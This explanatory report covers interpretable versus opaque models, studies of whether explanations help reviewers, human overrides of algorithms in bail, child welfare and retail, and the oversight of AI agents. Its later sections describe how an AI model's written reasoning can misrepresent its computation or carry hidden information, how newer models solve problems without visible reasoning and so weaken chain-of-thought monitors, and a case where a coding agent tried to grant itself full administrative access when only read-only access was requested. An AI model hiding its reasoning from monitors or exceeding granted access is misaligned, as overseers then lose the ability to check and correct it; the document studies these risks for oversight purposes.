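A total of 0 means a risk of about 5%, 2 means 27%, 3 means 50% and 4 means 73%. A 25-year-old who missed an appointment last year and booked six weeks ahead scores 4. If the receptionist remembers that the clinic cancelled the "missed" appointment, she can take off two points, which lowers the risk to 27%. She can also see that the list leaves out whether the patient has a way of getting to the clinic, and allow for that herself. A computer can choose the facts and the points by searching thousands of past bookings, even though the list looks simple enough for a manager to have written by hand.

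Rudin's main real-world example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. She reports that a model with three if-then rules, based on little more than age and past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. This shows that a simple model can match a commercial product, but not that either is good enough for a court or that no opaque model could do better.

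COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. With the clinic's four facts, the figure would be about 4%. A mistake changes a four-item score more, but a person is much more likely to notice it.

Reading a model can even help its builders make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team made larger gains by reading its models, finding faults in the data and correcting them. Interpretability and performance did not conflict there, but interpretability helped the model's builders, who had time to investigate, unlike a reviewer with three minutes per case.

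Rudin sees the main obstacle to interpretable models as commercial. A company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell a formula that fits on a card, and keeping its model secret protects its income. Dun & Bradstreet's appeal to trade secrecy is an example.

### How well the claim has held up

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, supports a moderate version of Rudin's claim. It tests generalised additive models, which work like the clinic's points, except that each fact contributes an amount read from a curve, so the risk can rise gently with age instead of jumping at 30. It compares seven of these models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 structured datasets, and finds no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

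*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark with 51 datasets, is less encouraging. Its strongest performers were neural networks, large collections of decision trees and, on small datasets, models already trained on many other tables. Combining several of these models gave the best results, but people cannot read the combined model.

So an organisation can often use an interpretable model if it accepts a slightly lower score, but it will often need an opaque one to get the last fraction of accuracy. It can measure the difference by training both on its own data, which costs little compared with a lawsuit over an unexplained refusal. In the benchmarks, an additive model with 40 curves and a four-line points system both count as interpretable, although the first is much harder to understand. The benchmarks also use fixed datasets, so they leave out the gain Rudin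 saw in New York, where the team improved the data after reading the model.

The claim is weakest for images and language. A head CT scan consists of millions of brightness values that mean nothing individually, so a points list cannot use them. Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage in analysing images and that interpretability is harder to define there. She still thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy, for instance with models that compare a new case with past ones. Such models are much harder to follow than a formula a person can work through by hand. For language, no short set of rules can draft a discharge letter. The clinic could use a readable model to predict missed appointments, but probably not to detect bleeds.

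### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

A clinic with an opaque bleed detector might ask the provider for explanations of its outputs. Rudin argues that explanations can never be completely faithful to the model. If an explanation matched the model in every case, the clinic could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the radiologist doesn't know which cases those are.

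This argument is strong against explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but weaker against a narrow statement about one case, such as "without this bright patch, the tool would not have marked the scan". Such a statement can be true without replacing the model, and the provider can test it by erasing the patch and running the tool again. The test is imperfect because erasing the patch makes the scan unlike any the tool has processed before, which alone could change the output.

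Even close agreement between an explanation and a model proves little about how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation could use race and make similar predictions even if COMPAS didn't use race. Her objection concerns COMPAS's inputs and doesn't settle whether it treats racial groups fairly.

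Overlays have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not how. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the overlay for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute" because both mostly trace the edges in the picture. People who demonstrate overlays usually show only the one for the correct answer, which makes the method look more informative than it is. At the clinic, an overlay on a calcium deposit helps because the location reveals the mistake. In a patch where a bleed could well be, the overlay will look the same whether the tool is right or wrong.

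### Whether explanations help reviewers

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised experiment with 457 clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), which Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) cite in *From model failure to system harm*. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. An AI model that worked normally raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it also showed an overlay on the chest X-ray.

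The researchers also showed some cases with a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, call pneumonia likely in any patient aged 80 or over. This model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without overlays and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit, but a hospital that counted on overlays to neutralise a biased model would be relying on an effect that a study of this size did not detect.

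The format of an AI's explanations may affect users' trust more than their accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 doctors diagnose 40 lung cases each with an AI assistant, whose explanations appeared as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors trusted and liked highlighted text most. They took longest with flowcharts and found decision trees the least work. The format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

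That experiment left little room for any explanation format to help, however, because the doctors made only about 31 mistakes in 880 diagnoses. They were right more than 95% of the time even when the assistant was less reliable. They also always had some explanation, so the study can't show whether an explanation is better than none. It does show that a provider who chooses a format by asking users which one they trust could pick one that doesn't make them more accurate.

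Readable models might do better, since the reviewer sees how the model actually works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Some participants could see the model's formula and others could not, but the predictions were the same.

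As expected, participants who saw a formula with only two facts were best at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice more closely when doing so would have helped them. Participants who could see the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect information overload, since someone following the arithmetic may pay less attention to whether the apartment is strange.

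The participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for small payments. A receptionist who uses the same four-line score every day would soon no longer need to study it, and might have more attention for an unusual patient. But the result undermines the assumption that a faithful, readable model necessarily helps its reviewer catch errors. A company that wants to claim this benefit should plant errors and test how well reviewers catch them with and without the explanation.

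### Relying on measured accuracy instead

If explanations add so little, a clinic could do without them and rely on evidence that the tool works. The philosopher Alex John London defended this position in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, which was reasonable because they had good evidence that it did. London thinks medicine should treat AI the same way, and worries that insisting on explanations could lead hospitals to choose less accurate tools. The Swedish screening trial fits his argument, because its results would be valid even if radiologists could not explain any of the AI's risk scores.

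The most serious weakness of measured accuracy is that it goes out of date. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used nationwide by the US Veterans Health Administration, whose false alarms increased over time. They also cite an analysis in which 44.9% of the radiology AI devices approved in the United States had received software updates, whereas the composition of drugs rarely changes.

An accurate output may also fail to improve anyone's health, and a harmful one may do less damage than expected. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers judged that a language model had given actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Clinicians kept 67 of these recommendations in their final notes. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed. Patient outcomes are therefore the best evidence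 for anyone relying on evidence instead of explanations, but they take far longer to collect than a score on old scans.

The radiologist also can't tell from an average whether a particular mark is wrong. Rudin makes a related point about judges using COMPAS, which doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime. A judge has to adjust for it, but she can't know by how much without seeing the calculation. The receptionist could easily make that kind of adjustment with the clinic's points list.

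Both sides have a good case, but for different decisions. When the data are structured and people have a right to contest the outcome, as with loans, it makes sense to try an interpretable model first and to demand proof that an opaque one is worth using. For medical scans, where no interpretable model performs nearly as well, repeatedly measuring the opaque model's performance protects patients better than overlaying an explanation on the image.

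### Why overseers read an AI agent's reasoning

Measured accuracy is hard to apply to AI agents, because they do long, open-ended tasks that may never recur. Overseers can watch an agent's actions, but an action often looks the same whether its purpose is good or bad. For example, an agent might delete a file because it is a duplicate, or because deleting it makes a failing test pass. If the agent's written reasoning includes the purpose, a monitor that reads it can tell these cases apart, possibly before the file is deleted.

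An agent produces far more text than a person can read, so a second AI model usually does the reading. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that this monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or a human review. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well overseers can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a system's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

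Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions that this method depends on:

1. The model writes its reasoning down, and needs to do so for difficult problems.
2. People can read the text.
3. The text matches the computation that produced the answer.
4. The monitor recognises harmful behaviour when the text reveals it.
5. Reading the text catches more than watching the actions alone.

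Readability is the easiest condition to check. A grader, usually another AI model calibrated against human ratings, can score a model's written reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds a measure of coverage, or whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer required. A text could score well on both and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

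Davies and Bearman describe three ways a model's written reasoning can fail to show how it reached its answer. First, the model may settle on an answer at once and then write a plausible justification. Researchers can detect this by adding a hint to the question that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Second, the model may need the extra steps of writing to compute its answer, while the words reveal little of the computation. Researchers can detect this by altering or deleting parts of the text and checking whether performance falls as expected. Third, the exact wording may carry hidden information. If so, the model should do worse when someone rewords the text without changing its apparent meaning. No single test detects all three problems, so Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results from a set of tests.

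A review of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 found that none had covered all five conditions, although at least one developer had reported on each condition. Anthropic's tests regularly found some unfaithful reasoning, but less in its more powerful models. The companies mostly test their own models with their own methods, so outsiders can't easily compare the results and would need access to the raw reasoning to check them properly.

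Deployers often don't have that access either. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning, and that some of Anthropic's models omit the reasoning by default. A clinic using an agent built on one of these models to manage appointments would have to leave most of this monitoring to the provider. Developers have reasons to withhold the full reasoning. Rivals could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

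### Models that depend less on written reasoning

In early 2026, OpenAI tested whether models could control what their written reasoning showed when researchers asked them to. The models were surprisingly bad at it, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide things from a monitor.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite disclosing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and had much more control over what it wrote. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) covered the dispute that followed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written a 2025 paper that urged developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

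In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control that reasoning. Models could do more without written reasoning when the underlying model was better at predicting text, and some changes to architecture also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models could both increase control over the reasoning. That complicates OpenAI's earlier finding that control fell with more of this later-stage training. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

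The UK institute came to a similar view from outside the company. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The limit for models the institute had tested before was problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

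These results mostly concern what models can do. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning unless told not to, and Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as readable and informative, though harder to monitor than before. But it is now less certain that a model must write down its plans to manage difficult work. For harmful tasks that need only a few minutes' thought, reading the model's text is no longer a reliable way to find the plan.

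### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

The conflict with performance is unusually direct here. Developers build a language model by training it to predict text, and they track progress with a measure called perplexity. If the model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects evidence that improvements in perplexity consistently increase what models can do without written reasoning. If that holds, developers can't keep a model dependent on its written reasoning without giving up some of the progress they are trying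 to make. draganover asks every leading developer to publish how perplexity relates to this ability in its own models, as OpenAI has done.

Developers face a similar choice about architecture. Researchers have built experimental models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, which could make them faster and more capable. Davies and Bearman note that no leading developer has confirmed using such a design. News reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra runs its calculations through the same layers repeatedly before writing each word, which would let it do more reasoning without writing it out. OpenAI had not clearly confirmed this.

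Keeping more of the reasoning in text also takes computing power. Particle.news' *OpenAI Publishes Framework Showing Chain‑of‑Thought Monitoring Bests Output‑Only Oversight* summarises OpenAI research in which longer and more detailed reasoning made models easier to supervise. In the research paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model could match the larger one's ability and was easier to monitor, but used more computing power overall. Suppose the large model writes 1,000 words using 10 units of computing power per word, and the small one needs 20,000 words at 1 unit per word. The small model would use twice as much computing power for each task, and the user would probably wait longer.

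Developers may also have to give up some useful training methods. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good could make the text a less faithful record of how it decides, although the same method might also teach it to reason more safely. Training a model to give more pleasing answers could indirectly have a similar effect, because the same parts of a model often produce both its reasoning and its answers.

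Training can also make a model's reasoning more useful to a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and Bakker (2026) added a final stage of training that rewards a model when reading its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. In three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative, this restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped models whose reasoning had not been degraded. The gains went together with more faithful reasoning, which suggests that the models were not satisfying the objective just by announcing their answers early.

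This is the best evidence so far that developers can counter the decline. However, the three damaged models differ from a leading model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning, and extra training may not restore that need. The training would also cost money. Davies and Bearman think most leading developers in the United States regard monitorability as important, but that each may hesitate to bear the cost without assurance that its competitors will do the same.

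## Records of human overrides in bail, child welfare and business

Courts, welfare offices and companies have let people overrule algorithms for years. Their records cover far more decisions than any laboratory experiment, but they rarely show which recommendations were wrong, so nobody can calculate directly from them how often people catch an algorithm's mistakes.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

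After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. In many courts, an algorithm estimates the defendant's risk of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) and recommends release or detention. The court learns whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again only if the judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data.

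Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 800 of the same 1,000 defendants, but disagree about some of them:

| | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Both would release | 700 | 70 |
| Judge releases, algorithm would detain | 100 | 20 |
| Judge detains, algorithm would release | 100 | Unknown |
| Both would detain | 100 | Unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is 90 out of 800, or 11.25%. The court's records can't establish the algorithm's rate, because the judge detained 100 of the 800 defendants it would have released. Counting only the other 700 gives 70 cases of misconduct, or 10%, which makes the algorithm look better than the judge. If she had spotted something alarming in the files of the 100 she detained, perhaps 40 of them would have committed misconduct if released. The algorithm's rate would then be 110 out of 800, or 13.75%, and her overrides would have helped.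 If only five would have done so, the algorithm's rate would be 9.4% and her overrides would have done harm.

Judges also differ in caution. A judge who detains anyone slightly risky will see less misconduct among the people she releases, even if she is no better than her colleagues at assessing risk. A simple comparison of misconduct rates therefore cannot separate skill from strictness.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm

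Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided both problems. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

These judges worked rotating shifts, so for defendants arrested at the same time and place, it was close to random which judge they got. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people. The method uses this as follows:

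1. Choose a cutoff on the algorithm's risk score and take all the defendants at or below it. These are the people the algorithm would release if it used that cutoff.
2. Work out what share of them each judge released, and the misconduct rate among those released. A judge who released all of them would leave no outcomes missing, and her rate would be a fair estimate for everyone's defendants. If there is no such judge, draw a line through the judges' figures and extend it to a release rate of 100%.
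3. Repeat this for other cutoffs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at different release rates.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The last step controls for strictness. A judge who releases 80% of defendants is compared with an algorithm that also releases 80%, so any difference in misconduct comes from which defendants each one releases.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the margin of error is wide. On average, the overrides raised defendants' misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% of judges had lower misconduct rates than the algorithm. They also generally had a smaller gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

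The judges chose so poorly that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to an estimated 14.7%. Total misconduct would still have risen, from about 13 cases per 100 defendants to nearly 15, because the judges had released only 83% of defendants.

Extending the line in the second step involves some guesswork, but Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they drew it in other ways. They also considered whether the judges were willing to accept more missed court dates to prevent violence. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

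It is harder to say how far the result applies elsewhere. Judges in this city generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The report included some facts the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charges, but judges had little chance to learn more from the defendant or the lawyers.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, came out differently. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomly chose the hearings in which the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation. A judge can err by releasing someone who goes on to misconduct, which the court sees, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, which the court doesn't see. Let b be the share of all defendants she releases who behave badly, w the share she releases who behave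 well, and g the share who would behave well if released. Her error rate is then

b + (g − w).

Nobody knows g, but random assignment makes it the same on average whether or not the judge sees the recommendation. It therefore cancels out when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other.

Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The tool never decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for its error rate, but the range was enough to show that the tool would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime.

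The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other, because a tool can be good at ranking defendants by risk and still recommend cash bail too often. In hearings where the judge had not seen the Wisconsin tool's advice, the tool recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations without adjustment, whereas Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to each judge's release rate.

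### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues also compared better and weaker judges. They defined "better" loosely, including any judge whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and, based on the algorithm's data, for similar defendants. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

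The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers built a model of each group's habits, which used only the algorithm's inputs to predict whom the judges would release. Defendants released by the better judges committed less misconduct than those their model would have released, so the other information was helping these judges. Defendants released by the weaker judges committed more, so these judges would have done better by sticking to their habits.

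The weaker judges were reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also swayed by unrelated cases. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

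Weaker judges set money bail more often, while better ones more often imposed supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford, and less to race. Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they imposed, which could prevent misconduct, rather than from better predictions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the evidence about the better judges' use of information suggestive because the study included only 62 judges.

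### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

The algorithm in the bail study worked as intended, but a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what staff did when a tool did not. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the tool has used government records about the family to give most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool marks the call for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

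The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of the real figures, so workers had seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls marked mandatory | 66% |
| Calls marked mandatory by mistake | 57% |
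| Score of 11 to 15 shown, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Workers followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, and they were especially good at spotting families whose scores were too low. Their suspicions tended to be right. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county provided services to the family in more than half of those where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

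De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers managed this because they could still hear the caller and look up the original records, which were correct. They had also learned to assess calls without a score. Newer staff who have always worked with a score might not do as well.

This is good evidence for keeping discretion. A fully automated system would have treated two families with the same displayed score identically, however wrong one of the scores was. Nobody could ethically run such an experiment on purpose, and the workers were making real decisions without knowing that anyone would study them. Their discretion also did not make the tool useless. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after introducing it, but the share of investigations that led to new services rose from 18% to 21%.

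However, the workers in the study may not have realised that the scores were wrong. A caller might have described something alarming, and a worker who acted on that would have protected the child without reporting a faulty tool. The fault also didn't affect families at random. Replacing a figure with zero changes nothing for a family with no record, so the affected families differed from the rest before anyone saw a score. The outcome data are also incomplete, because the county did not find out what an investigation would have revealed about the families it didn't investigate.

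The study also cannot show whether the workers improved on the tool when it was working, because the "correct" score is itself only a prediction. Most of the bail judges did not improve on their tool. Discretion could well make decisions slightly worse when a tool is working and still prevent serious harm when it breaks down.

Even this protection may be inconsistent. More than half of the calls mistakenly marked mandatory were still investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had produced wrong recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

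### Overrides that a company ignored at random

A company can measure the value of its staff's overrides by carrying out some and ignoring others. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) reports such a test at an American car parts retailer. The retailer's tool identified poorly selling products for each store to remove from its shelves. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations.

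For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some randomly chosen stores and ignored them in others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products. The retailer could see the results of both keeping and removing products, so there were no missing outcomes to estimate.

Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but they increased it by more than 23% for parts new to the market. The overall effect was negative because the great majority of the parts were older.

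The researchers think the buyers did better on new products because the tool had no sales history to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealership, which buys them from the manufacturer, so manufacturers know early which parts are failing, and the buyers could ask them. For older products, the tool already had the sales figures, and the buyers' opinions made its decisions worse. Hiring managers seem to have had a similar problem. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, whom Angelova and colleagues cite, found that the managers who most often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires.

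The retailer's experiment is the clearest evidence here of what overrides do, but its method suits only decisions where mistakes do little harm, such as which spark plugs a shop stocks for a year. A court could hardly ignore a random half of its judges' decisions to detain.

### Parole officers who chose closer supervision

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) describes overrides more favourably. In Georgia, an algorithm scores people leaving prison on parole from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision, but parole officers can choose a different level. The study examined 8,352 people whose scores were close to a boundary between two levels. For 1,254 of them, officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, and for 941 they chose more lenient supervision.

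Stricter overrides were associated with a three-year re-arrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. Lenient overrides made no significant difference, which suggests that officers could spend less effort on some people without increasing crime.

Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers can identify people who benefit from stricter supervision. The data don't establish this, because an override also changed how closely officers watched the person. If closer supervision reduces re-arrests for everyone, officers could have chosen people at random and had the same success. A better test would be to give the same extra supervision to people chosen by the algorithm and compare the results.

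It is also doubtful whether the groups were comparable. The study relies on a random match between officers and parolees, but the officers chose whom to supervise more strictly. The researchers argue that officers were strictest with people who seemed more dangerous, so the true benefit may be larger than their estimate. These people did have more convictions for violence, but they were also slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property offences, which could make re-arrest less likely.

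### Removing, improving or limiting discretion

The bail study makes a strong case for taking the override away from most judges. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating the decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year. But if a court took the override away from every judge, it would lose the better decisions of those who improve on the algorithm, and no judge could step in if the algorithm had a fault like Allegheny County's.

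Replacing people's choices with an algorithm's can also slow work. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. Suggesting a completion date for each case, without changing the managers' role, raised that share by about 4 points.

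A court could also let only its best judges override the algorithm. This could work in principle, because judges who did well in the first half of the bail study tended to do well in the second half too. But a court that picked its best judges after a year or two would often pick the wrong ones. A judge with an average caseload in the study released about 500 people, so her misconduct rate has a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points, which is more than the 2.4 points by which the average judge fell short of the algorithm.

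Seniority is a poor substitute for such records. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, had corporate IT support staff solve technical problems with and without a tool that suggested solutions. Only those with moderate experience did significantly better with it. The least experienced couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The most experienced were the best equipped to judge, but rejected correct suggestions, partly because they felt responsible for anything that might go wrong. In the mammogram experiment, by contrast, the most experienced radiologists coped best with wrong advice, so experience seems to help people resist bad advice even though it can also lead them to reject good advice.

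Training might help more judges. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching them to consider what a defendant can afford before they set bail, and regularly telling them what happened to the people they released. Both ideas are sensible, but the study did not test them.

Pressure alone doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), a later study by the same researchers, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because it changed the consequences a judge might face for them. People may therefore follow an algorithm to protect themselves. They may also follow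 it because their employer insists, as a lawsuit over a health insurer's use of an algorithm alleges. A rise in agreement with an algorithm therefore does not show that people's judgement has improved.

The third option is to limit discretion to cases where people are likely to know something useful. George Mason University describes how the car parts retailer could do this, with buyers choosing which products to stock and the algorithm deciding which stores get them. This would use what buyers hear from manufacturers and leave them with far fewer decisions. The retailer could divide the decisions this way because it had measured where overrides helped. A court or hospital would need similar evidence to do the same.

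An organisation could also cap the number of overrides. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) conclude that a caseworker with a fixed number of overrides should use one only if its benefit now exceeds the value of saving it for later. Suppose she has one override left and two decisions to make. If half of all overrides would achieve nothing and the rest would bring an average benefit of 10, saving it is worth 5 on average, so she should use it now only for a benefit above 5. If a few cases would benefit enormously, she should wait for one of those.

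Records from homelessness services in St. Louis broadly fit the model. When places in one type of housing had recently come free, which makes an override easier to justify, caseworkers used more of their overrides to send people there. They also departed from the usual rule most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. The model predicts this early use when overrides bring fairly similar benefits from case to case, though staffing and intake schedules could also explain it. If caseworkers had a limited number of overrides and used them in the same way, a family's chance of an exception could depend on the day it asked for help.

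The model also assumes that the caseworker knows how much good each override would do, which most of the bail judges evidently did not. A cap would limit the damage done by people who lack this knowledge, but would not help them choose better. It would also be dangerous if the tool broke down. In Allegheny County, workers could have reached a strict cap just when they most needed to overrule wrong scores. Any organisation that sets a cap should therefore lift it as soon as overrides start to rise unexpectedly.

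## Usage data and experiments on approving AI agents' actions

An AI agent that writes software may ask its user to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day. Most are harmless, but approving the wrong one could delete a company's data. The agent's provider can record every answer and can also plant a dangerous request to see who refuses it.

### How a coding agent asks permission

A coding agent combines a language model with an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two interact. The user sets a task, and the model requests an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The program carries it out and returns the result, and the model requests the next action. A session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. The program can pause before any action and ask the user to allow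 or refuse it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users who find such prompts tiresome have several alternatives:

| Arrangement | What happens before an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The user allows or refuses it | Constant interruptions |
| Standing rules | The program applies a rule the user set earlier: allow, ask or refuse | A rule may not fit a later case |
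| Sandbox | The program confines the agent to an isolated area | It needs setting up and can block legitimate work |
| Automated check | A second AI model allows or blocks it | The user has little insight into the decision |
| No prompts | Nothing | A harmful action goes straight ahead |

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from two companies and reviewed 21 proposals for better permission systems. The agents mostly offered either frequent approval prompts or an automated reviewer that users could not inspect or control very well. None of the proposals fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and enforcement that does not depend on an AI model's judgement.

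Anthropic calls its automated check "auto mode". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version, in which the agent can read files and make edits inside the user's project without a check. The user can review and reverse those edits later. Most other actions go to a second AI model, which first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the same evidence with longer reasoning, which clears most false alarms. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot sway it.

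When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to manual approval prompts. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the check stopped the agent when it tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

### What the approval records show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic thinks the difference suggests that many people approve the permission prompts by reflex.

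The figures are consistent with that but don't prove it, because a careful user would also approve most requests if most were safe. Rejecting a plan often means only that the user would prefer a different approach, and a plan contains far more choices to disagree with than a request to run a test. The 39% does show that the same users will object when they have an opinion about what they see.

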